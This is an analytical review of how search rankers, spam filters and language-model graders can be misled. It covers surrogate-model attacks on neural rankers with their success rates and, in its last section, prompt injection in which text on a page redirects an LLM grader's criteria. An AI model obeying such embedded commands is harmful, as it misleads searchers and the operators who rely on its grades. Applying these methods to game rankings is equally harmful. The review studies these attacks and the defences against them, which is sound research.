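Frequent retraining was the only remedy the researchers found effective. In their tests, the attacks got more than 99% of previously blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After the researchers retrained both filters on messages in which they had altered the spam in the same way, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack. This is good evidence that a learned judge can recover, but the researchers knew which messages were spam because they had altered them. A mail provider can find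 out from its users, who can see that a message is selling something however many innocent words it contains. But someone who reads the second kettle page sees a slightly padded page about kettles and probably doesn't report it.

*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that can detect when its performance may be falling and retrain itself without human help. In tests on blogs, this greatly reduced how often the classifiers needed retraining. But the method detects declines in performance as spammers change tactics, so it may miss errors the classifiers have made from the start.

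### Google's hand-crafted signals

Fortune (2023), reporting from the US antitrust trial, cited Nayak as saying that Google declined for years to use AI in its search engine because it believed people should build and understand its ranking systems.

The trial also made public *thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2019), an email discussion among Google engineers. The language model BERT had just displaced nearly all the earlier work on a feature that answers searchers' questions directly. Eric Lehman predicted that a deep-learning system would soon outperform the relevance algorithms Google had built up over 20 years, though he thought machine learning was much less suitable for other parts of ranking. The engineers then discussed why they often preferred their own "artisinal" systems. They wanted to make narrow changes with predictable effects, anticipate errors, work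 on the system at scale, and avoid relying too much on metrics. The published copy blacks out the details under each point, but the emails are still useful evidence because the engineers wrote them before the government sued in 2020.

The U.S. Department of Justice published notes of a February 2025 call with HJ Kim (Exhibit PXR0356) that describe how engineers build hand-crafted signals. Kim put almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank in this category. The engineers look at the data, choose a curve, and work out the threshold at which the signal should take effect. In the extreme case, somebody picks the midpoint of the curve by hand. If a signal handles an unusual case badly and the press notices, the engineers can change how it responds to similar cases.

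The companion exhibit, PXR0357, contains notes on Pandu Nayak's demonstration of an internal debugging tool in January 2025, also published by the US Department of Justice. According to the notes, the tool lists the results for a query with their scores on each top-level signal, and can compare any two results signal by signal. An auditor could use it to see which signal had put one page above another. But if that signal came from a neural network, the tool alone would not show why the network had scored the page as it did.

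Kim's notes also cover page quality, which Google measures with a score called Q*. They describe it as a notion of trustworthiness that is "hugely important even today". It depends largely on the site and changes little from query to query. The published copy omits the explanation of what Q* is about. Kim said people complain most about page quality and that AI makes the problem worse. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the September 2025 court ruling as finding that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". Publishers control their own pages, so they can change much of what the score is based on.

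This evidence is limited because the exhibits are partly redacted notes, not transcripts, and they describe early 2025. A Google lawyer took part in Kim's call, and the company was resisting demands to share data with competitors, so it had a reason to emphasise how much skilled work its signals required. The notes also don't record how much each signal matters, and two or three opaque signals could affect the results more than a hundred readable ones. Nayak named another learned signal, RankEmbed, which represents queries and pages as lists of numbers and compares them. He also said Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a larger role, so Kim's "almost every signal" may no longer be accurate.

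Google's internal presentation *Lessons from the Deep* shows search methods on a spectrum from counting and heuristics, through simple machine-learning models, to deep learning. The argument about hidden errors applies mainly to deep learning, because engineers can read the simple regressions behind many hand-crafted signals. Google has had some success in making the output of even a deep-learning model more transparent. Nayak said that DeepRank's output could be split into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results.

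### Harder for whom to detect

Gaming of rule-based signals was not always easy to see either. A cloaked page serves one copy to crawlers and another to readers, so a reader has nothing to compare it with. Outside researchers such as Wu and Davison could compare the two copies, and a search engine can too, if the site doesn't recognise its second visit as a crawler's.

Private blog networks, which are groups of sites that a seller runs to provide links to paying customers, are harder to detect because the seller designs them to look legitimate. In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought 12 packages of links, priced from $6 to $86, for 12 websites they had set up on expired domains. Most of the packages used such networks, typically with each link in a blog post of several hundred words on a related subject. Four of the 12 websites rose from outside Bing's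 top 50 to first place for a search. On Google, even the expensive packages brought no apparent improvement, and two of the sites that received them fell. The researchers thought Google might have recognised the networks and penalised the sites.

The same kind of gaming could thus succeed on one search engine and fail on another. Outside researchers could also detect it. Van Goethem and colleagues built a classifier that recognised members of these networks from their text and links. It was 98.7% accurate and identified 3,552 members among 52,777 websites. The sellers had imitated the features of a good site, as the sceptics predict in the third step of their argument, but running a network still left patterns that a trained model could find, so a learned judge can make some gaming easier to see.

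| Kind of gaming | Reader | Outside researcher | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Sees the repetition, unless the text is hidden | Counts words | Counts words |
| Cloaking | Sees only one copy | Compares two to four downloads | Compares downloads, if the site does not recognise its crawler |
| Private blog network | Sees an ordinary blog | Trains a classifier on text and links | Can do the same with far more of the web's links |
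| Fluent edits aimed at a learned score | May notice some padding | Has the page but usually not the score | Has the score and perhaps earlier copies, but must judge whether the page improved |

The sceptics' argument is strongest for readers and outside researchers, who usually can't see a page's score or how it changes. A search engine that keeps old copies and scores can list every page that crossed the 0.50 threshold after an edit. But the list would also include pages that crossed it because they got better, as the first kettle page might have done if its owner had just deleted the text about the grandmother, so somebody has to judge whether each edit helped readers. If 10,000 pages crossed the threshold in a month and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take almost 1,700 hours. A computer could count the word "kettle" on the same pages in a few seconds.

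Searchers' behaviour is a cheaper source of evidence, but it reveals little about a single page. Google's *Ranking for Research*, an internal talk, calls the link between what users do and the quality of their results "tenuous". Google needs a lot of traffic to draw conclusions from users' behaviour, and individual examples are hard to interpret. A page that answers an unusual question may get only a few visits a month, too few for clicks to show whether it deserved a score of 0.48 or 0.53.

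## How much an outsider must know to mislead a hidden ranker

Google keeps its scoring secret so that spammers cannot target it. The case for learned judges depends on their weaknesses staying hard to find, which they will if secrecy works. But Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past email filters by adding words they had chosen without sending any test messages, which suggests that secrecy may not be enough. Since 2022, several research groups have run similar experiments on neural rankers, and some have varied how much the attacker knows.

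### Three levels of access

An attacker has what security researchers call white-box access if they have the ranking model itself, including the numbers it uses to compute scores. They can then calculate how much changing any word on a page would change the page's score. Normally only the search engine's staff have this access, unless the engine uses a model that anyone can download.

Ordinary publishers have what research papers call black-box access to a search engine's ranker: they can enter queries and see the order of the results, but not the scores. They can see how other people's pages rank with one search per query. Learning how the ranker treats an edit to their own page takes much longer, because they have to put the edit online and wait for the engine to crawl the page again.

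An attacker with no access never queries the hidden ranker, but still knows which search they want the page to appear in and can download public rankers and their training data.

### Practising on a copy

Many of the attacks rely on a surrogate model, a copy the attacker trains to imitate the hidden ranker. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built three copies of different quality and measured how much each helped the attack. They used MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million short passages with search queries. For each query, a word-matching formula fetched 1,000 candidate passages, and a small public neural ranker based on the language model MiniLM ranked them. MiniLM served as the hidden ranker, so the attacker could see its order but not its scores.

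The attacker begins by collecting rankings. Whenever MiniLM places one passage above another, the two become a training example for the copy, S. A common way to train it is to reduce a loss such as

loss = max(0, 1 − S(query, higher passage) + S(query, lower passage))

If the copy gives 2.1 to the passage MiniLM ranked higher and 1.8 to the other, the loss is 0.7, because the gap of 0.3 is 0.7 short of the target of 1. Training widens the gap until it reaches 1.

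The best copy was trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries. On new queries, 73% of the passages in its top ten were also in MiniLM's. A copy trained on only 200 queries shared 41%. The last copy was trained without MiniLM's rankings, on a public set of questions and answers called Natural Questions. It shared 27%, only slightly more than the word-matching formula's 23%.

Because the attacker owns the copy, the attacker has white-box access to it. The attacker can find out which words move its score, try hundreds of small edits, and use only the best one on the real page. Chen and colleagues picked the best edit with a weighted sum:

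total = α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance

Relevance is the copy's score for the edited passage, and coherence is another model's estimate of how naturally the new text follows from its neighbours. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, tested a similar attack and found that an attacker gives up little rank to get natural prose. Success stayed high as α, the weight on coherence in the sum, rose from 0 to 0.95, and fell only when relevance had no weight at all.

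### The attacks of 2022 to 2024

In the EMPRA tests, one 43-word passage ranked 91st for a search asking whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. It said what the vitamins contain and that pregnant women need more of some nutrients, but not who else could take them. The researchers ran several attacks on the passage, using the best copy of the ranker for attacks that needed one.

PRADA, which Wu and colleagues published in 2022, replaces up to 20 words with near-synonyms. It changed "minerals" to "metallurgical" and raised the passage to 49th place. Two other attacks from 2022 insert up to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start, and both raised the passage to first place. Brittle-BERT, from *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, uses whatever fragments raise the copy's score, and here it produced gibberish. PAT also tries to keep its added text fluent, though on this passage it broke off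 in the middle of a word.

Chen and colleagues' method, IDEM, has a language model write sentences that connect the query with the passage, then uses the copy of the ranker to choose one and decide where to insert it. The sentence it added was grammatical but made a confused claim about who cannot take the vitamins, and the passage rose to second place. EMPRA represents each sentence of the passage as a list of numbers, shifts those numbers towards those of the query or the top-ranked passage, and turns the result back into words. It added 21 words that mostly repeated the passage's own facts in the query's wording, and the passage rose to first place.

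In a broader test, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 queries and, for each, five passages that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th. With the best copy, Brittle-BERT moved 81.3% of these passages into the top ten, IDEM 87.4%, PAT 30.6% and PRADA 3.5%. With the copy trained on 200 queries, the success rate fell to 33.2% for Brittle-BERT and 74.8% for IDEM. With the copy that had never seen MiniLM's rankings, it was 43.4% for Brittle-BERT and 65.3% for IDEM.

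Bigdeli and colleagues ran EMPRA on the same kind of test. It moved 95.6% of the passages into the top ten with the best copy and 83.1% with a copy trained on 200 queries. With four models trained only on other data, it moved between 74.3% and 85.2%. An attacker who had studied 200 of MiniLM's rankings was therefore no better off than one who had picked a suitable public model. Even the attacker with a public model needs to run one search, because EMPRA uses the top-ranked passage for the query it targets.

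On this test, keeping the rankings secret would have lowered an EMPRA attacker's result by 10 to 21 percentage points. Nobody in these comparisons attacked with MiniLM's own weights, but doing so could have added at most 4.4 points to EMPRA's best result on this measure.

The simplest attack in both papers is to put the search query once at the start of the passage, which requires no copy of the ranker. This moved 86.9% of passages into the top ten, more than EMPRA achieved with any of the four public models. It is a milder version of what the owner of the kettle page did to a word-counting formula, yet against a neural ranker trained to recognise relevant text it worked almost as often as the best attack the researchers devised. A search engine can look for pages that contain a query word for word, so a copy mainly helps the attacker get the same effect less obviously.

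### Why edits carry over from the copy to the hidden ranker

Two rankers trained on the same examples tend to learn the same scoring patterns, including bad ones. Suppose an outsider's copy of the hidden ranker adds 0.5 to a kettle page's score if the page opens with the words of the search, and 0.2 if it names a brand of kettle. The hidden ranker adds 0.4 for the opening and subtracts 0.1 for the brand. Making both edits raises the page's score by 0.7 on the copy but only 0.3 on the hidden ranker. Adding only the brand raises the score on the copy and lowers it on the hidden ranker. The more training data the two rankers share, the more of their scoring patterns will agree in direction, as they do for the opening.

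One such shared bias shows in where IDEM inserts its sentence. Rankers of this type tend to give extra weight to the beginning of a passage. When Chen and colleagues let IDEM select the position, it selected the beginning 84% of the time with the best copy, 74% with the 200-query copy, and only 22% with the copy trained on Natural Questions. Apparently, only the copies trained on MiniLM's rankings had learned its bias toward beginnings.

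Brittle-BERT needs a good copy of the ranker more than IDEM does, because it searches for any fragment that raises the copy's score and so exploits many quirks that the real ranker doesn't share. IDEM uses a separate language model to write sentences without any information about the ranker, and uses the copy only to choose among them. These sentences work because they add the query's subject to the passage, which most rankers reward.

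Edits can also carry over to a third ranker that the attacker never studied. The EMPRA paper tested passages edited with the copy of MiniLM on two other public rankers, based on the language models ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. The edits moved 92.2% of the passages into ELECTRA's top ten and 89.6% into DistilRoBERTa's. MiniLM and these two rankers use different underlying models, but all three learned to rank from MS MARCO. Shared training data may therefore explain why the edits carried over, but the result doesn't prove this because the three rankers also have a similar design.

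### Attacks by newer language models

More recent attacks use large language models to write the text. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing an attacker with no access to the ranker. The researchers used in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its instructions, without further training. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o three misleading health documents on unrelated topics, then asked for a new one on the target topic, without consulting the ranker during the writing.

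One experiment used 49 health topics, with web documents that human assessors had already labelled as helpful or harmful. For each topic, it used up to ten documents of each kind and measured the share of helpful ones that a generated document outranked. The average was about 90% across four rankers. Two of the rankers used OpenAI's embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison. The weights of these models are secret, but that gave no visible protection. On one of them, the generated documents outranked up to 96.4% of the helpful ones.

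GPT-4o did about as well without the example documents. When it was given only the question and the position to argue, its texts in one case outranked 99.2% of the helpful documents. By contrast, rewording existing harmful documents often lowered their ranking. This is likely because a new text written entirely about the query looks highly relevant, whoever writes it. The rankers judged relevance and did not check whether health claims were true.

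Some of the high-ranking documents weren't misleading. On the 22 topics about COVID-19, only 68% of those that GPT-4o wrote from unrelated examples took the false position, by GPT-4o's own judgment. For a smaller DeepSeek model, it was 31%. The study shows that an outsider can write high-ranking text without access to the ranker, but it overstates how often that text would deceive a reader.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, instead used a great deal of feedback. Their method, CRAFT, trains the attacker's language model. The model first wrote sentences to insert into passages, and MiniLM re-ranked each edited passage. The researchers kept the sentences that worked well and trained a new model to write more like them. They then trained it on pairs of sentences, one that had moved its passage into the top ten and one that had just failed to, so that it would prefer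 the successful one. This last stage raised the share of passages reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

The best earlier attack in the same test, EMPRA, reached 43.5%, far below the 95.6% reported in its own paper. This was partly because the 200 test queries were unusually hard; CRAFT's first stage had failed to produce strong enough edits for 125 of them. On a separate set of 200 queries from TREC's 2019 evaluation, CRAFT reached 79.5% and EMPRA 78.7%. CRAFT's lead was larger for passages that started at the bottom of the 1,000 candidates, where it moved 56.9% into the top ten, compared with EMPRA's 44.2%.

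The comparison may also favour CRAFT because it had learned from MiniLM itself, while Brittle-BERT and IDEM were apparently run without a close copy of MiniLM. On the 2019 queries, those two methods scored almost exactly what they had scored earlier with the copy trained on Natural Questions.

Feedback from the ranker helped CRAFT. A second version, built on a different language model, moved 37% of passages into the top ten after learning from all the training examples, but only 11% after learning from 40% of them. The researchers say the trained model needs no further access to the ranker, but their published procedure for using it ranks several edited versions of each passage and keeps the best, so their results still depend on feedback from a ranker.

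An attacker can get that feedback from a public model. The researchers tested CRAFT's edits on four rankers that it had not trained against. The edits moved 43.1% of passages into the top ten on both ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, close to the 44.5% on MiniLM, the ranker CRAFT had trained against. The figure was 27.6% on a newer embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19.0% on RankZephyr, a ranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The edits were thus less effective on rankers that were less like MiniLM. RankZephyr may also be more robust in general, although language-model rankers are exposed to prompt injection, which CRAFT does not use.

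Unless otherwise noted, each figure in the table is the share of passages ranked 51st to 100th that an attack moved into the top ten, with MiniLM as the target. The results for PRADA, PAT and Brittle-BERT come from Chen and colleagues, who ran these methods for comparison with their own.

| Attack | Change to the text | Result using the target's rankings | Result without them | Differences in setting |
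|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query placed first | The query, once | Not needed | 86.9% | 1,000 MS MARCO queries |
| PRADA (2022) | Up to 20 words replaced | 3.5% | 1.9% | Same queries |
| PAT (2022) | Up to 12 tokens added at the start | 30.6% | 2.7% | Same queries |
| Brittle-BERT (2022) | Up to 12 tokens added at the start | 81.3% | 43.4% | Same queries |
| IDEM (2023) | One sentence of up to 12 words | 87.4% | 65.3% | Same queries |
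| EMPRA (2024) | One passage of added text, about 30 tokens | 95.6% | 74.3% to 85.2% | Same test design, but uses the top-ranked passage in every case |
| In-context learning (2025) | A whole new document | Not tested | Outranked about 90% of helpful documents | 49 health topics, at most 20 existing documents each, four rankers |
| CRAFT (2026) | One sentence, about 20 tokens | 44.5% | 19.0% to 43.1% | 200 queries, many of them hard; the last range is for four other rankers |

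With the best copy, PRADA raised the rank of 78% of passages, but rarely far enough for a searcher to notice. Its low figures therefore don't necessarily mean that neural rankers resist small edits. Several papers count any rise in rank as a success, and by that measure almost every method here succeeds most of the time.

### What a live search engine adds

The main objection to this research is that it tests attacks on one part of a search engine in isolation. The target is usually a public ranker trained on MS MARCO, the queries come from MS MARCO or from TREC evaluations built on it, and the page is already among the 1,000 candidates passed to the ranker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack is useless if the page never gets through the earlier retrieval stage. That stage may be a weak defence against these attacks, because adding a query's words to a page should also help it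 in a word-matching search. But most pages on the web start far outside the first 1,000, and these experiments do not show how many of them an edit could bring in.

The edits are also large relative to the passages. EMPRA's 21 words lengthened the 43-word vitamin passage by about half, but would lengthen the 300-word kettle page by only 7%. One added sentence might make little difference to a long page's score, though this depends largely on how the engine scores long pages. In the health experiment, the rankers split each document into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and used the score of the best piece. Against such a system, an attacker needs to improve only one piece.

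A live engine then combines the neural ranker's score with other signals. Suppose the neural score has a 30% weight in the total, and an edit raises a page's neural score from 0.5 to 0.9. The page's total rises by 0.12. If the page in tenth place was 0.2 ahead, the edited page stays outside the top ten, even though it might have ranked first on the neural score alone. Google's page quality score also depends largely on the site, so a page on a new site with a sentence perfectly aimed at the ranker may still lose to an ordinary page on an established site.

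Live feedback is also slow. To build its training data, CRAFT used 1,000 queries with ten passages each, and tried sentences at several positions in every passage. If a publisher had 100 pages and the engine crawled each one daily, trying just one edit for each of the 10,000 query-passage pairs would take 100 days. During that time, competitors would change their pages and the engine might change its ranker. The laboratory tests, by contrast, edit one passage at a time and leave the others unchanged.

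Even with unlimited feedback, some attempts to promote a page fail. In the CRAFT study, a language model sorted a sample of 200 failures by cause. Among passages that had started at the bottom of the list, 67 of 100 failed mainly because the added sentence and the query did not fit together. In one case, the passage was about waiting times for disability hearings and the query was about the length of a day on Venus. Among passages that had started between 51st and 100th, the most common cause was that the added sentence repeated what the passage already said.

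None of these studies tested a commercial search engine. The OpenAI embedding models are commercial and hidden, but they ranked about 20 documents at a time with no retrieval stage, site signals or spam filter. Van Goethem and colleagues reached the top of Bing's results without knowing its formula, but they did so by buying links, so their result is little evidence about whether fluent edits can change a page's rank when a live engine uses a hidden neural ranker.

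These objections are good reasons to doubt that the success rates would hold on Google or Bing, but they are much weaker evidence that secrecy protects a ranker. Retrieval, site reputation and slow crawling would hinder an attacker even if the neural ranker's weights were public. Hiding the weights and scores did little to stop the best attacks in the laboratory, where those obstacles were missing.

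### Google's argument in court

In the US antitrust case, Google has argued against giving competitors its spam scores, saying that fighting spam depends on obscurity and that spammers could use such data to work out how its systems recognise them. In response, the plaintiffs proposed giving the data only to approved competitors that met security standards and accepted audits, so publishers would not see it unless it leaked.

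The experiments partly support Google's argument. An outsider sees only the order of pages in search results, which depends on many signals. A list of pages with their spam scores would isolate one signal, so an attacker could train a copy of the spam classifier directly. Better information about the target did help some attacks on rankers. Brittle-BERT succeeded more than twice as often when its copy of the ranker was trained on 6,837 queries instead of 200.

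Secrecy may also protect a spam classifier better than it protects a relevance ranker. An attacker can use a public relevance ranker as a stand-in for a hidden one because many rankers are trained on similar public data. Google's current spam labels are not public, so a home-made spam classifier would probably behave less like Google's. The studies tested only rankers, so this is a guess. If it is right, a leak of spam scores would do more damage than a leak of ordinary rankings, at least until Google retrained the classifier.

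To settle the dispute over secrecy, researchers would need to run an experiment on a live search engine with its operator's cooperation. They would set up harmless pages and divide them at random into four groups. The first group would get edits chosen using the real ranker's weights, the second would get edits chosen using a copy trained on its rankings, and the third would get edits chosen using only public models. The fourth, the control group, would get neutral sentences of the same length, to account for any benefit from simply updating a page. After the engine had crawled the pages again, the researchers would compare the groups' final positions and their scores from the neural ranker.

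The gap between the group edited with the real weights and the group edited with public models would show how much protection secrecy provides. If both groups did equally well and beat the control group, secrecy would be providing very little. If neither beat the control group, the protection would be coming from the rest of the engine. If 20% of pages in one group reached the top ten and 10% in another, about 200 pages per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

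## How easily language-model graders are misled

An attacker who knows little about a neural ranker can still mislead it by adding the words of a query to a passage. A language-model grader should do better, because engineers can explain in its instructions the difference between answering a question and merely mentioning it. But taking instructions as text also creates a weakness that other learned judges lack. A publisher can add text to a web page that influences the grader as if it were part of those instructions.

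### How a page reaches the grader

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of using a language model to judge pages. In pointwise grading, as in UMBRELA, the model scores one page at a time. In pairwise ranking, it picks which of two pages better answers the query. Comparing every pair among 100 pages takes 4,950 comparisons, so this method becomes slow as the number of pages grows. In listwise ranking, the model puts a whole list of pages in order. In setwise ranking, it picks the best page from a small group, and a program repeats the question with other groups until it can order all the pages.

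In all four formats, the model receives the grading instructions and the page as a single text. A typical prompt describes the grades, gives the query and the page, and ends with a request for a number. A label such as "Passage" shows where the page begins, but the label is only more text. The model's answer depends on everything it receives, including any sentence on the page about how to grade it. TF-IDF doesn't have this problem, because nothing written on a page can change the formula that counts its words.

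In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute successful attacks to two failures. A model may not separate the page's content from its own instructions, or it may stop applying its original criteria when the page contains conflicting ones. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments measured how often attacks succeed and did not test the two causes separately.

Putting markers around the answer being graded does not seem to protect graders much. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a set of tests for models that grade AI-written answers. With the markers, attacks on graders of translations still succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as without them.

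A publisher can try to mislead a grader with prompt injection, which is text written to instruct the model, or with content-based manipulation, which uses ordinary text with no command in it. The owner of the kettle page would be using prompt injection if they added text telling the grader what grade to give, and content-based manipulation if they only repeated "descale kettle".

Prompt injection is easier to recognise than an inserted phrase such as "descale kettle", which honest pages on the subject also contain. An honest publisher has no reason to give a grader instructions, so their presence is evidence of gaming. Publishers can hide the instructions from readers, but search engines already look for hidden text.

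### Query words in nonsense text

Much of the later work starts from *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had nine language models grade 4,222 passages that search systems had returned for 129 queries from TREC's 2021 and 2022 evaluations. Human assessors had already graded all the passages from 0 to 3. OpenAI made three of the models, and Anthropic, Cohere and Meta made two each.

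Each model was tested with three sets of instructions. The first described the four grades and asked for a number. The second asked for an explanation before the grade. The third, adapted from the best instructions in Thomas and colleagues' study, asked the model to consider what the searcher wanted and how trustworthy the page was.

The human assessors gave 33% of the passages a 2 or a 3, which the researchers counted as relevant. With the basic instructions, GPT-4 marked 53% as relevant, Claude 3 Opus 61% and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%, so these models produced many false positives. The assessors judged 44% of the passages that GPT-4 marked relevant to be irrelevant, but only 8% of those it rejected to be relevant. GPT-4o marked 32% as relevant, and the assessors judged 31% of those to be irrelevant.

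The researchers read the false positives and found that many contained the query's words but didn't answer the query. GPT-4's false positives contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected. But this difference could have had another cause, so the researchers ran an experiment.

For each of the 53 queries from 2021, the researchers made a nonsense passage of 100 words drawn at random from an old collection of American English. For each combination of model and instructions, they also took 50 real passages that both the human assessors and the model under test had graded 0. They then inserted the query once at a random point or scattered its words through the passage. None of these passages answered the query, so the correct grade was always 0.

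With the basic instructions, GPT-4 gave the highest grade, 3, to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query, or about 14 of 53. The sample is small, so the percentage is imprecise, but a competent grader should not have made this mistake even once. GPT-4 did better when the query's words were scattered and when its instructions asked for more than a number.

The model made more errors on the real passages, but they were smaller, and it usually gave these passages a score of 1. The real passages were harder to judge because a search system had returned them for the query. Most of the other models were also susceptible to some degree. GPT-4o resisted much better than most, especially on nonsense, though every model had more trouble with the real passages.

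The researchers also began each passage with a sentence claiming that the passage answered the query perfectly. All the larger models except Command-R+ still gave every nonsense passage a 0, and they made only modest errors on the real passages. This was a weak test of prompt injection because the added sentence praised the passage but did not instruct the model to do anything.

The researchers compared the graders by mean absolute error, which here equals the average grade because the correct grade is always 0. A grader that gives a quarter of the passages a 3 and the rest a 0 has an error of 0.75. Across the 27 combinations of model and instructions, those that agreed better with humans on ordinary passages tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.68 for inserted query words and −0.58 for the claim of relevance. Squared, these correlations mean that agreement accounted for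 less than half of the variation in how easily the graders were misled. Graders given the basic instructions, for example, agreed well with humans but were much more easily misled by inserted query words.

A search company that tests a grader only on ordinary passages could therefore choose one that is easy to mislead. Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which matching words also influenced human assessors' judgements.

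### Commands, reworded queries and plausible filler

All nine of those models are now old. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, July 2026), also from RMIT in Melbourne, reports tests on two newer ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The researchers added text in eight languages (Arabic, English, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese) to passages from TREC's 2022 evaluation. The graders used UMBRELA's instructions and a second published set that breaks relevance into criteria.

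The added text was either a command to the grader or the words of the query. The researchers also tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove anything that looks like an injected command from each passage before grading. In the filtered tests, they also added rewordings of the query written by GPT-OSS-20B and natural-looking text that a person had checked was irrelevant. The table gives the false-positive rates for text added in English.

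| Text added in English | GPT-OSS-20B, no filter | GPT-OSS-20B, filtered | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% or 22% | Not reported | 23% or 26% | Not reported |
| Query phrase | 27% | 21% | 38% | 29% |
| Command | 69% | 25% | 54% | 30% |
| Reworded query | Not reported | 23% | Not reported | 32% |
| Irrelevant but natural-looking text | Not reported | 24% | Not reported | 35% |

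Commands did the most damage without the filter, but the filter removed most of their effect, which fits the idea that prompt injection is powerful but conspicuous. According to the paper, the standard filter usually missed query phrases, but a version instructed to look for them removed nearly all of them. The paper does not specify which version produced the filtered figures. Some rewordings got past the filter, possibly because it was looking for exact matches.

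The language of a command made a large difference. Commands in Russian raised Qwen3's false positives to 62%, while those in Irish raised them only to 31%. For GPT-OSS, commands in Swahili gave 18%, lower than with no added text, so the paper's claim that injections raised false positives in every language is too strong. When researchers added query phrases, the effect of language was statistically significant, but language alone accounted for only about 0.14% of the variation. With almost 175,000 observations, even a tiny effect would be significant.

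The content-based results should be read cautiously because they come from a preliminary workshop paper that gives two different baselines. The false-positive rate on unaltered passages is 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen3 in the paper's text, but 22% and 26% in its results table. Depending on the baseline, irrelevant natural-looking text in English raised the rate by 9 or 12 percentage points for Qwen3, and by only 2 or 5 for GPT-OSS.

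The filter may have caused some of this rise. Vo and colleagues noticed that it sometimes removed or changed honest text, which could cause false positives, but they gave no results for filtered passages with nothing added. With the filter on, Qwen3's false positive rate was between 27% and 32% for every other kind of added text in every language. The 35% rate is only modestly higher, and the rate for the same kind of text in Irish was 28%. The study shows that plausible filler can get through a filter meant to catch commands, but gives only a rough idea of how much the filler raises grades.

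### When pages compete for first place

Commands can also change how a model ranks pages. Qian and colleagues gave a model two or four passages and noted which it ranked first. They then added a command to one of the other passages and had the model rank them again. They counted the attack as a success if that passage now came first. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, format, attack and set of queries.

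One attack replaces the ranking task with an easier task that the altered passage is bound to win. A second attack keeps the task but changes what counts as relevant. The first has to fit the kind of answer the ranking program expects, so the attacker needs some knowledge of the format. The second is the more realistic threat because it doesn't require that knowledge.

On the 2019 TREC queries, the attack on the criteria succeeded at least 99.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in every format, but only 27% of the time against Qwen3-8B in pairwise ranking. Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable. One possible reason is that they follow instructions better, including an attacker's.

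Yin and colleagues repeated these experiments and added more models. They mostly got similar results, though they found that an error in one of the original attacks had made models return invalid lists. The table shows how often the attack on the criteria succeeded in their tests when the command came at the end of the passage. Most of the models' names include their size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

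| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
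| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3% | 5% | No valid lists |

Vulnerability clearly tends to increase with model size, but there are exceptions. In pairwise ranking, Qwen3-0.6B was far easier to mislead than the 1.7 and 8 billion parameter models of the same family, and Gemma-3-27B was harder to mislead than Gemma-3-12B. Low vulnerability figures also do not always indicate resistance. Gemma-3-1B often failed to produce usable answers, and it ranked worse than a plain word-matching formula even without an attack.

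Setwise ranking was the most vulnerable overall. Listwise ranking protected only the smaller models, and no ranking format protected the larger ones. Using a model that activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time also made no difference.

Flan-T5, an older model family from Google, was the exception. Attacks on the two sizes tested succeeded only about 3% of the time on average in pairwise and setwise ranking. Qwen and Gemma models of similar size were mostly far more vulnerable, though Gemma-3-1B, which gave unusable answers, averaged 8%. Flan-T5 couldn't produce a valid list with or without an attack, so its listwise results don't show resistance.

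Flan-T5 uses one part of its network to read the input and another to write the answer. In the reading part, each word's representation can draw on the words both before and after it. The other models process text in one direction only. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions helps Flan-T5 resist commands near the end of its input, but they did not test this explanation, and differences in training could also be responsible.

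Flan-T5-XL, the model that best resisted commands when comparing pages, did not rank them much worse than the best model when there was no attack. On a scale where 1 is the best possible order for the top ten results, it scored 0.69, while the best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.75. But when Farzi and Dietz used the smaller Flan-T5-large to grade pages one at a time, it agreed with people barely more than chance would. Flan-T5-XL may therefore be of little use for giving pages absolute grades.

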